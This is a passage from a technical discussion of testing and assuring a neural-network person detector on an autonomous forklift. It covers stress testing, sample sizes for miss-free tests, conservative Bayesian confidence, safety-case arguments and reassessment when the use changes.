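Recall is the share of people the detector finds. The pooled recall of 0.653 hides a drop to 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk, although the lower figure is based on only 22 people. The corresponding miss rates, 0.347 and 0.75, are far higher than the forklift's miss probabilities, partly because they count each person in each image, including distant people who may not be in danger.

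When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, the overall recall was still 0.653, but the stated uncertainty was 15 to 25 times that of the pooled estimate, depending on the type of object. They present this as a correction of false precision, but much of the difference follows from the formula. Each situation has its own two notional observations, so splitting the same data into 20 situations multiplies the average uncertainty by roughly 20, regardless of how the detector performs. For people, even the larger uncertainty is only 0.0017. An engineer who looked only at the combined result would still miss the problem with fog, so the method is useful mainly for its separate results for each situation.

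They also lead to a useful rule. If a situation has low recall and low uncertainty, the weakness is known and the developers should improve the model. If recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high, they should test more before deployment. For the forklift, it makes sense to apply the rule to each situation's contribution to harm and to fill in the two remaining cases:

| | Little uncertainty | Much uncertainty |
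|---|---|---|
| **Risk looks too high** | Improve the network or the protection around it | Restrict use in that situation and test more |
| **Risk looks acceptable** | Spend the effort elsewhere | Test more before relying on it |

Herd and colleagues put fog at dawn or dusk among the situations that look adequate but uncertain. That classification seems wrong, because recall there was only 0.25. If the 22 observations were independent, the 95% upper bound on recall would be about 0.42, well below the pooled figure. Some of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence, but the result still suggests poor detection in these conditions. Their advice to restrict use in such conditions or collect more data there is right either way.

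Three sensitivity tests show how far to trust the figures:

- **Prior assumptions.** The two notional observations normally count as one success and one failure. Shifting them from mostly failure to mostly success moved the recall in fog from 0.22 to 0.28, but the recall on clear days changed only in the fourth decimal place.
- **Scarce data.** The detector met one truck on a foggy night and missed it. The raw recall is 0, while CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is a more sensible response to a single observation.
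- **Mislabelled conditions.** Moving up to half of the clear-day observations into snowy nights raised the recall there moderately. Moving them into fog had a visible effect even in small amounts.

Herd and colleagues' formula shows that mislabelling can create false confidence in the results for rare situations, although they conclude that it doesn't and that it mainly blurs the situations together. If just 1% of the clear-day observations were labelled "fog, dawn or dusk", about 42 people would join the 22 already there. Expected recall would double to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the wrong figure look better supported.

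### Searching for rare failures

A simulator can help engineers find dangerous situations they haven't thought of and failures that are very rare within a known situation. Random simulation is a poor way to search because it produces few failures. In 1,000 random encounters, the forklift's new detector would miss about three people.

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. The miss probability p is estimated from N simulated encounters as:

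p ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if the network misses the person in encounter xᵢ and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that encounter in real use, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability of the simulator choosing it.

Suppose engineers simulate 500 people lying down, 400 partly hidden and 100 upright, and the network misses 100, 4 and 0 of them, respectively. The raw miss rate is 10.4%, about 35 times the true rate. To correct this, each miss is weighted by the situation's share of real encounters divided by its share of the tests. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a person lying down and 0.09/0.4 = 0.225 for a partly hidden person. The estimated miss rate is then (100 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.225) / 1,000 = 0.29%, close to the true rate of 0.299%.

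The method is weakest in the situation that engineers have simulated least. A miss of an upright person would have a weight of 9, so one miss would quadruple the estimate to 0.0119. If the simulator never produced upright people, the formula could not correct for their absence.

A good Q can be hard to find. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts Q over several rounds. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains another approach, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the forklift, engineers could estimate how often it comes within 2 metres of a person, how often it then comes within 1 metre, and how often it then makes contact, and multiply the three estimates. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they said the number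 of dimensions in realistic scenarios is a key limitation.

Adaptive stress testing instead aims to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning problem in which an adversarial program chooses disturbances and learns from the results. The program loses points for unlikely disturbances and for runs that end without a failure. One early use was to test a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions.

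Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial planning software for a self-driving truck in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. A second method, which trains a diffusion model to generate dangerous errors, caused collisions in 3.1%, or nine runs.

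Both programs were designed to make the truck crash, so neither percentage measures how often it would normally crash. A higher percentage isn't necessarily better, because adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one failure pattern, whereas the diffusion model found more varied failures that needed less improbable errors. Warner and colleagues grouped the failures from adaptive stress testing into three patterns and found that errors in distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Developers can act on these results more easily than on 300 separate crashes.

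The error sizes came from an assumed requirement for the sensors, not from measurements of real ones. The search is therefore useful before anyone has chosen a sensor, but the estimated likelihood of each failure is only as realistic as the assumption. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* points out, none of these methods guarantees safety, because they don't check every possible scenario. A search that finds no failures may have missed some.

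### Weighting errors by their consequences

Engineers can use their knowledge of which errors are dangerous when they train a network. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. It starts with a risk function ρ(s, ε), the expected future penalty for making error ε in state s, where the state includes the other aircraft's relative height and the time until it is close. For a more cautious estimate, engineers can average over only the worst outcomes.

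Corso and colleagues used the function in two ways. They added it to the training loss, so that training penalises a dangerous error more than a harmless one:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ε)

The factor λ sets how much the risk counts. They also used the function to decide which training images to generate, giving each state the weight:

w(s) = (highest ρ for any error in s) − (ρ for no error in s)

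Because of the subtraction, states in which a collision is unavoidable get a low weight even though the danger is extreme, since detecting the other aircraft no longer helps. The highest weights go to states in which there is just enough time to avoid a collision if the network detects the aircraft now. For the forklift, the highest weights would go to images of people slightly beyond its stopping distance.

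The evaluation used 1,000 simulated encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. Training on targeted images led to 33% fewer near collisions than training on evenly spread images. The new loss alone helped only slightly, and combining it with targeted images brought the reduction to 37%. For a developer with limited time, it therefore seems best to improve the choice of data first.

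Corso and colleagues ignored false detections because these don't raise the risk of a mid-air collision. The forklift's developers couldn't do this, since a false detection can make the forklift drop its load. Corso and colleagues' method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state, which excludes systems that track objects over time. They state that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

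More recent work gives more weight to dangerous errors in the scores that developers use to compare networks. A standard overlap score gives similar values to a predicted box half a metre too far away and one half a metre too close, but only the first makes a vehicle brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that measures whether the predicted box covers the side of the object facing the vehicle. Combined with a standard score, it had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate in simulation, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision.

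Liao and colleagues also added a similar measure to the training of a network that plans a car's path from sensor data. Its collision rate on a standard benchmark fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its ordinary detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version with the higher collision rate.

Two other studies score individual errors. *EPSM* (2025) weights each missed object by how important it was to detect it and how severe a collision would be. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate how hard a car would have to brake for an object it had missed, and how much speed it would lose by braking for an object that wasn't there. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical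 errors. One system falsely detected fewer cars than another (about 36,000 against 40,000) but would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking, because its false detections lasted longer.

These scores also contain errors. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that looked critical were not in the vehicle's path, because the filter ignored lanes and would count a car on the opposite side of the road. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases that deserve a closer look, but not for certification.

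### Where targeting fails

A situation that nobody lists gets no tests or data. CUBICS weights only the situations its users have defined, so it would miss a case like the plastic curtain described earlier.

Adding conditions quickly creates too many combinations to test; six conditions with five ranges each give the 15,625 cells mentioned earlier. Engineers can merge cells that seem alike, but the merged average may hide a weakness in one of them. Alternatively, they can cover every pair of ranges from different conditions at least once with as few as 25 well-chosen encounters. But one encounter gives almost no information about the probability of a miss, and a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a crouching person in dark clothes in a dim aisle, could still go undetected.

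Labelling can miss the cases engineers are looking for. Hüger used a detector to find images with hidden or distant pedestrians. If it finds nobody in an image, the image gets no such label and ranks lower, even if someone is standing there. The results support this, since the detector being tested missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the selected images but 95.5% in the random ones. For the forklift, engineers should label encounters from a source other than the camera network, such as people reviewing the video or a record of who was where.

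Developers also risk tuning the network to the cases they test, for example if they stage every fall with the same mannequin in the same orange overalls. Staged encounters need separate training and test data, like any others, so the final test should use new mannequins, clothes and places. After retraining, developers also have to retest the other situations. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others.

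Some of the effort is worth reserving for tests that don't follow the ranking. The ranking reflects only what engineers already know or suspect, so tests based on it keep covering the same situations. A random sample of real encounters avoids this bias. If a kind of encounter makes up 1% of demands, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, even if nobody has thought of it. Engineers can also use the sample to check the estimated shares and the pooled miss probability.

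Such a sample will usually find fewer failures than a targeted test of the same size, so it can look like a waste of money if it is judged only by the failures it finds. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates methods separately on how accurately they estimate performance and how quickly they find failures, with random sampling as the baseline. The forklift's engineers might use 300 of 1,000 encounters for the random sample. The share is a judgement, and it should be larger in a new building or with a new type of vehicle.

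Random sampling is unlikely to find the rarest problems. People whom the network and both scanners always miss could push the forklift over its limit of five joint failures per million encounters. Engineers would need about 600,000 random encounters to have a good chance of including one such person. They can look for these cases with less effort by asking night-shift workers and maintenance staff to try to fool the vehicle, using a mannequin instead of themselves. TR 5469 similarly recommends physical tests to uncover dangers that the hazard analysis missed, although these tests cover far fewer conditions than a simulator.

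## Judging whether the confidence is sufficient

After the tests, an assessor, ideally someone who neither built nor tested the network, has to decide whether the results are good enough for the risk. The risk equation limits how often the network may miss a person, but it doesn't determine how sure the assessor must be that the network stays within that limit.

The standards give little help in deciding how much confidence is enough. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each SIL but doesn't say how confident an assessor should be that a system has reached it. A British study group on nuclear safety discussed a principle called "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted it when the paper was written. Engineers often settle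 on 95% confidence, but only by convention.

### How many tests a claim needs

If the network misses each person with probability p, and the encounters are independent, it detects everyone in n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the run without a miss must be so long that a network exactly at the limit would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

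With the scanner as a backup, the limit is 0.005. The formula gives 2.9957 / 0.0050125 = 597.6, so the engineers need 598 encounters without a miss. Without the scanner, the limit is 0.000005 and they need about 599,000.

If the network misses one person, the engineers have to count both ways in which a network at the limit could do at least as well, with no misses or with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

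At a limit of 0.005, this requires about 950 encounters. Each further miss adds roughly 300.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a network with a true miss probability of 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 75% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | About 1,550 | 93% |

A network with a miss rate one-fifth of the limit would still fail the shortest test almost half the time, so developers who believe they have a good network may prefer a longer test of 1,260 encounters that allows up to two misses.

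They have to choose before they see any results. Suppose they plan 598 encounters, see one miss, and then extend the test to 950. A network exactly at the limit can now pass at either stage, so its overall chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%. If they extend the test after every miss, that chance keeps growing.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters represent real use and that the person reviewing the video recognises every miss. If the reviewer notices only nine misses in ten, 598 encounters with no recorded miss support an upper limit of about 0.0056 on the miss probability, rather than 0.005. Dependence between encounters can raise the limit much further. In an extreme case, the network either always or never detects a given worker. If the 598 encounters involve only 20 workers, they then count as only 20 tests, and a miss probability of 0.14 is still plausible.

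### Where testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a typical requirement for flight-critical software, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

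Butler and Finelli also checked whether developers could demonstrate the required reliability by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

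Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements often cannot be met, and even more often cannot be shown to have been met. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

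According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. This figure follows from treating every failure probability as equally likely beforehand, which gives a probability of (n + 1) / (2n + 1) that n further trials will be free of failure.

The forklift fleet operates 100,000 hours a year and meets about 550 people a day. After 598 clean encounters, the network has about a 50% chance of getting through its first day without missing anyone. A network that misses one person in 1,000 is well within its limit but would still miss someone every two days, so an early miss need not be alarming. The limit can be this high because the scanner and the worker's own reactions prevent most of the accidents.

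Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. A system with one input a month and tests lasting a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. The forklift is partly such a case. At ten seconds each, one computer could replay 599,000 recorded encounters in about ten weeks, but recording and labelling that many independent encounters would take the fleet three years. A simulator could produce them faster, but the engineers would have to show that the network misses simulated people about as often as real ones.

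### Adding prior belief, conservatively

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge, expressed as a probability distribution, with the test results. But few people can honestly state a complete distribution for a miss probability, and whatever they invent to fill the gaps can make the answer too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the part they are willing to defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic distribution consistent with it.

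Suppose the forklift's engineers are 90% confident, before testing, that the miss probability is at most 0.001. They base this on the same network's record in a similar warehouse and commit themselves to nothing about the other 10%. For a run without misses, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at 0.001 and the 10% just above the limit of 0.005. A worse network would be easier to expose, because it would be less likely to produce a clean run. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the network meets its limit is at least:

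0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 187 encounters, instead of 598. After 598 it is 99%.

The prior belief reduces the testing needed only if the engineers start with more than about 63% confidence. At 50%, they need 734 clean encounters, more than with no prior belief at all, because the method assumes that all their remaining doubt is of the kind testing removes most slowly. This simple version of the method also stops working if the network misses even one person. In the worst case, the engineers' 90% confidence was all in a network that never misses anyone, which the miss has disproved. They would then have to add a belief about how small the miss probability could plausibly be.

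For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby get a much larger benefit. If thorough analysis has made assessors 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can justifiably expect about 10n more. An airliner's software might need 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year. Testing it for 10,000 hours without a failure would support that expectation, and each year of service would support the next. They mention the objection that the earliest users bear more risk, and reply that the risk is tolerable from the start.

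That multiplier isn't available for the forklift's detector, since nobody can be 95% confident that it never misses a person. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, look for something comparable. They divide a network's error into three parts:

- an irreducible part, for example where people disagree about the right label
- a part due to the chosen design, because even the best network of that design may fall short
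- a part due to imperfect training.

They suggest that good development could give some confidence that the second and third parts are zero. This seems optimistic for a network that detects people in a warehouse. A belief such as "at most 0.001, with 90% confidence" is easier to defend, and their framework also allows it.

Most versions of the method also assume independent demands and an unchanging mix of situations. Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence matters little when failures are rare, but they want more research on it. The example of the 20 workers suggests dependence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025), another extension, gives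 worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future.

An assessor should examine the source of the prior belief most closely. If the engineers are 90% confident because they looked at the test results early, they are counting the same evidence twice. If their confidence comes from the supplier's quoted rate of one miss in 10,000, they are treating an unexplained figure as a probability.

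### The cost of being wrong

It is tempting to claim something modest and then treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues describe an engineer who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 0.00001 and concludes that it is surely below 0.001. They show that this doesn't follow. If the engineer's doubt is x and the claimed limit is y, the worst case is that the system always fails when the claim is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as:

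y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

For this engineer, the result is about 0.01, ten times the supposedly safe figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

The forklift has other safeguards, so a wrong claim about the network would not make an accident certain. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a more general formula:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the claim is true + doubt × risk if it is false

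With one scanner, a network at its limit leads to one strike per million hours, and a network that never detects anyone leads to 200. If the assessor is 95% confident that the network is within its limit, the worst case is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200, or about 11 strikes per million hours. If a second scanner reduces joint scanner failures to one demand in 20,000, the same calculation gives 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.55, which is within the tolerable rate of one. The second scanner therefore lowers both the performance required of the network and the confidence the assessor needs in it.

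A useless network would be very unlikely to pass a sound test. One that missed even 2% of people would get through 598 independent encounters only about six times in a million. The assessor should worry more that the test itself was unsound, perhaps because the vehicle carries a different version of the network. With one scanner, each percentage point of probability that the test was unsound could add two strikes per million hours. The usual 5% allowance may be acceptable for bad luck in sampling, but it is far too high for the chance that the whole test was invalid.

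If the confidence falls short, the developers can sometimes make a weaker claim. At Sizewell B, the computerised protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive statistical testing later supported it.

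*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the same trade-off in terms of integrity levels. Someone who is 90% confident of SIL 3 might, with some further modelling, be 99% confident of something better than SIL 2. The weaker claim helps only if it still satisfies the risk equation. For the forklift with one scanner, a claim of one miss in 100 would be easier to support but would allow twice the tolerable strike rate.

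### Confidence arguments

Statistics can't rule out that a test is unsound, so developers also need reasons to trust the test. Those reasons belong in the confidence argument that accompanies the main safety argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) summarises a method in which developers attach confidence arguments to three kinds of assertion: that the stated context is right, that a piece of evidence is valid, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence. They give grounds for believing each assertion, list the remaining weaknesses, called assurance deficits, and explain why these are no cause for concern.

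| Assertion in the forklift's safety case | Assurance deficit | Possible reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people enter the path per hour (context) | The rate was measured in a quiet month | The vehicle's log shows the rate, and the operator lowers the speed if it rises |
| The network missed nobody in 598 encounters (evidence) | One reviewer may have overlooked misses | A second reviewer checked every video independently and found none |
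| The network and scanner together keep strikes within the limit (inference) | Both may fail on people lying down | None with one scanner, so the developers must change the vehicle |

The third column matters because, as the last row shows, a developer can describe a weakness carefully and still have no good reason to accept it. "We are not aware of any such accident" would be a poor reason to accept a weakness in a vehicle that has been running for only a month.

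How much doubt may remain depends on the software's contribution to the risk. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, define four levels for defence projects. For the claim that software meets its safety requirements, they are roughly:

| Criticality | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|
| Critical | None |
| High | Some, after all reasonably practicable steps, if it is unlikely to lead to a violation |
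| Medium | Some, if it would lead to a violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
| Low | Some that could lead to a violation, though not in normal operation |

No amount of sampling can meet the first standard, since a test always leaves some doubt about the miss probability. Under this framework, testing alone could not support a Critical claim for a neural network. At the lower levels, the wording is specific enough for an assessor to check. If the developers call the plastic curtain an "exceptional circumstance", for example, the assessor can ask whether they defined it beforehand and how often it occurs.

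Hawkins and Kelly also list the limits of each type of evidence. Tests may not trigger every possible output, reviews are subjective, and field experience may come from a setting unlike the one where the software will be used. The supplier's figure has this last weakness. Two kinds of evidence help most when they have different limits, so a review of the training data would add more to the forklift's 598 encounters than another 100 encounters of the same kind.

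### Scoring confidence

A long safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that small doubts can add up to a large one. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to score each piece of evidence and calculate a score for the whole argument.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found a case with an implausible result for nine of the techniques and had no suitable example for the other three.

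One of their cases involves 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that it was not under control, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. With another technique, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety from 90.0% to 86.4%. Under a third technique, a hazard log by two engineers with well-documented competence records would score highly even if the records showed that both were incompetent.

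Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system. The evidence for the techniques was thin. One team had run an experiment with 31 students, and another had asked 21 experts for their opinion after a presentation.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the fault lies in calculating a score for an argument that isn't sound. In their method, assessors first find and resolve objections, then check that each conclusion follows from its premises. They calculate a score only if the argument passes both steps, so strong evidence that a hazard is not controlled would stop the process before scoring. Their method also multiplies confidence in a claim by confidence in the conditions it depends on. If assessors have 90% confidence in the evidence about the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete,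 the result is 76.5%. If they had almost no confidence in the list, the result would correctly be close to zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on the number of hazards. Suppose assessors have 95% confidence that the forklift won't hit anyone and 50% confidence that it won't drop a load on anyone. The average is 72.5%. If the assessors split the collision hazard into ten, one for each aisle, and give each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of example contrived, because each aisle would have only a tenth of the test data, which would justify less confidence. That is true if the data are encounters recorded aisle by aisle. But if the confidence comes from one brake test that applies in every aisle, splitting the hazard wouldn't reduce that confidence.

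The reply deals with most of the counterexamples, though largely by leaving the difficult decisions to people before any calculation starts. Graydon and Holloway had also asked for evidence that different assessors reach similar scores and that low scores go with more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby hope their method will prove valuable, and they acknowledge that participants in several studies showed little enthusiasm for scoring. Except in special cases, they have also given up their earlier method of multiplying the confidence in all the claims, because the result was always very low (36% for twenty claims at 95% each).

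For the forklift, the developers could reasonably use a score to compare two ways of spending the same money, but the score would be a bad reason to approve the vehicle.

### Three positions on a poorly understood network

Even when testing finds no failures, the engineers cannot explain why the network detects people or predict when it will stop detecting them. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

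Dong and colleagues, whose method adds up a network's errors over its operational profile, rely on statistical evidence. Zhao and colleagues defend the same approach, arguing that probabilities suit machine learning well because it is inherently uncertain. They would also let the operator start with restrictions and relax them as evidence from service increases confidence. On this view, 598 representative encounters without a miss are enough for the forklift to rely on its network when the limit is one miss in 200. The operator might run it at reduced speed for the first few months. Using the network without a scanner would be impractical, because the same reasoning would then require 599,000 encounters.

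Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a neural network as thoroughly as high confidence requires. They would trust it as little as possible and rest the critical claims on simpler parts that engineers can assure conventionally. The strictest version of this position gives the network no credit at all. The scanners would then have to fail together on no more than one demand in 200,000, so even the pair that fails on one in 20,000 would not be good enough.

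They also accept designs that rest on weak assumptions about the AI. With that pair of scanners, the network only has to detect nine people in ten. Engineers could support this with 29 encounters without a miss, but they would still have to justify the figure for joint scanner failures. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it isn't feasible to validate such independence by testing.

Lohn argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that certifiers must also know how a network performs on inputs unlike those it was trained and tested on. He proposes a separate kind of integrity level for this, with a required failure rate for each category of input, from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution. He tested five image networks on 1,000 photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkness. Performance mostly declined gradually. Many small obstructions did more harm than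 one large one that covered the same area. The networks are long out of date, but the experiment shows that engineers can measure the decline.

The forklift's engineers might find the following, again with illustrative figures:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Miss probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 97% | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| Somewhat different, such as a dusty lens | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
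| Very different, such as a new plastic curtain | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

The total is about 0.004, just within the limit. If the share of very different conditions doubled to 1%, the total would rise to about 0.0065 and the network would exceed the limit. Under Lohn's position, the forklift can therefore run only after the engineers have measured the decline and estimated how often each kind of departure occurs. The frequency estimate is the weak point because it includes conditions nobody has seen yet.

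Lohn thinks detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a car with a sleeping passenger can't simply hand over control. The forklift can usually stop, so a good monitor could replace some of the measurements.

The first position is adequate for a limit of one in 200 if the warehouse stays much as it was during the tests. Since it won't, Lohn's measurements are worth adding. But if the operator can afford a second scanner, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is the most attractive of the three, because it relies least on a network that nobody fully understands.

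### Questions for the assessor

Evidence can look impressive in total and still be in the wrong place. These questions help to find such mismatches:

- **Did the developers test where people could get hurt, or where testing was easy?** A random set of 598 encounters includes about six people lying on the floor. Even if the network detects all six, a miss probability of 39% remains plausible for them. With a second, low-mounted scanner that would just be acceptable, but with one scanner the limit is one in 500.
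- **Does every protective layer have evidence to match its importance?** The developers may have tested the network for months and taken the scanner's failure rate from a data sheet. To confirm one failure in 1,000 demands with 95% confidence, they would need 2,995 successful stops in a row.
- **What result would have led the developers to reject the network?** If they can't name one, or chose it after seeing the results, the test was not much of a test.
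- **Do several pieces of evidence share a weakness?** The training data, the test data and the prior belief may all depend on the same labelling team. A mistake in its instructions would then affect all three.
- **Which single assumption would do the most damage if it were false?** For the forklift, it is probably that the network and the scanner fail independently. An assessor who finds ten pages on image quality and one sentence on independence should send the safety case back.
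- **Is any of the effort unnecessary?** With two scanners and a limit of one miss in ten, another 10,000 images of upright workers in good light would add almost nothing. The developers could spend that money on finding out whether the forklift drops its load when it brakes.

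## Repeating the assessment when the network or its use changes

An assessor who approves the forklift approves one network in one vehicle and one building. Risk contribution belongs to that use, not to the network, so it can rise although nobody has touched the weights. Six kinds of change call for a new assessment:

| Change | Forklift example | What it alters in the risk equation |
|---|---|---|
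| More demands | The warehouse adds a shift | Demand rate |
| New places or people | Technicians often lie on the floor to repair conveyors | Miss probability, and perhaps the scanners' failure rate |
| A protective layer removed or degraded | Staff mute a scanner that stops the vehicle too often | Probability that the layers fail |
| Greater reliance | Workers no longer bother to step aside | Probability that the layers fail |
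| A retrained network | The supplier sends a new version | Miss probability |
| Drift in the inputs | Lamps dim, and a new supplier wraps its pallets in reflective film | Miss probability |

Adding a shift or installing a new version requires a decision, so the operator can insist on a reassessment first. Reliance and drift can develop without anyone deciding on them, and only monitoring will reveal them. EASA accepts reliance but not overreliance, and the difference is whether users can still oversee the system. It wants tests to verify that they can, though a test before deployment provides little evidence about people's habits a year later.

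### The same forklift at a busier site

Suppose the forklift has both scanners, with the second mounted low, so that they fail to stop it for one person in 1,000 whether that person is standing or lying down. The network misses 0.00299 of people. With two entries per hour, the forklift hits someone about 0.6 times per million hours, which is within the limit of one. The operator then moves it to a site where people enter its path 20 times per hour:

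permitted miss probability = 0.000001 / (20 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.0005

That is a tenth of the old limit, so engineers now need 5,990 encounters without a miss instead of 598, by the formula for miss-free tests. The unchanged network would produce about six strikes per million hours, six times the tolerable rate.

Running the longer test would be pointless, because this network would miss about 18 people in it. The operator could instead install gates that keep entries to about three per hour, or add backup scanners at both heights. If the backup scanners cut joint scanner failures to one in 20,000, the network would be allowed to miss one person in 100 and would pass easily.

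The calculation changes only the demand rate, so it probably underestimates the risk. In a busy aisle, people hide one another and have less room to step aside. The network's miss probability also depends on the mix of situations. If 2% of entries involved someone lying down instead of 1%, it would be about 0.005, and the forklift would be at its limit even at the old site.

EASA's 2024 guidance has an objective for such cases. Before reusing a trained model, applicants should compare its intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new application needs. They also check the documentation, the licence and the required level of development. For models that are already approved, EASA sets out what to repeat after four types of change, here simplified:

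| Change | Forklift example | New data | Model training and tests | Tests on the vehicle's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Another warehouse | Yes, for the differences | Mostly repeated | Yes |
| Application | Detecting pallets as well as people | Yes | Repeated | Yes |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | No | Repeated | Yes |
| Computer that runs the model | A cheaper processor | No | No | Yes |

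EASA does not expect applicants to validate the requirements again for a new installation. This could go wrong in a case like the forklift's, where the requirement became ten times stricter when the forklift moved. Comparing performance with the new requirements would reveal this, so it makes sense to do that first.

### How much old evidence survives

The network's record from the first warehouse still provides some useful evidence at the second. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to count such evidence in part, rather than in full or not at all. In their example, a self-driving vehicle has operated without failure in winter, and an assessor wants to support the claim that its failure probability in summer is at most 0.001. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, and 80% confident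 for each season that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. Under these assumptions, they find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and that further winter scenarios add less and less.

Some of their figures look too high. For 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, they give a guaranteed confidence of about 0.899. But a set of beliefs that meets all their stated conditions gives only 0.847, so 0.899 can't be the minimum.

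The belief that the new situation is "no worse" also has a deeper problem. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that, under this belief, a very long clean record can eventually lower confidence in the new situation. The better the old record, the harder it is for anything to match it, so the record favours the 10% possibility that the new situation is worse.

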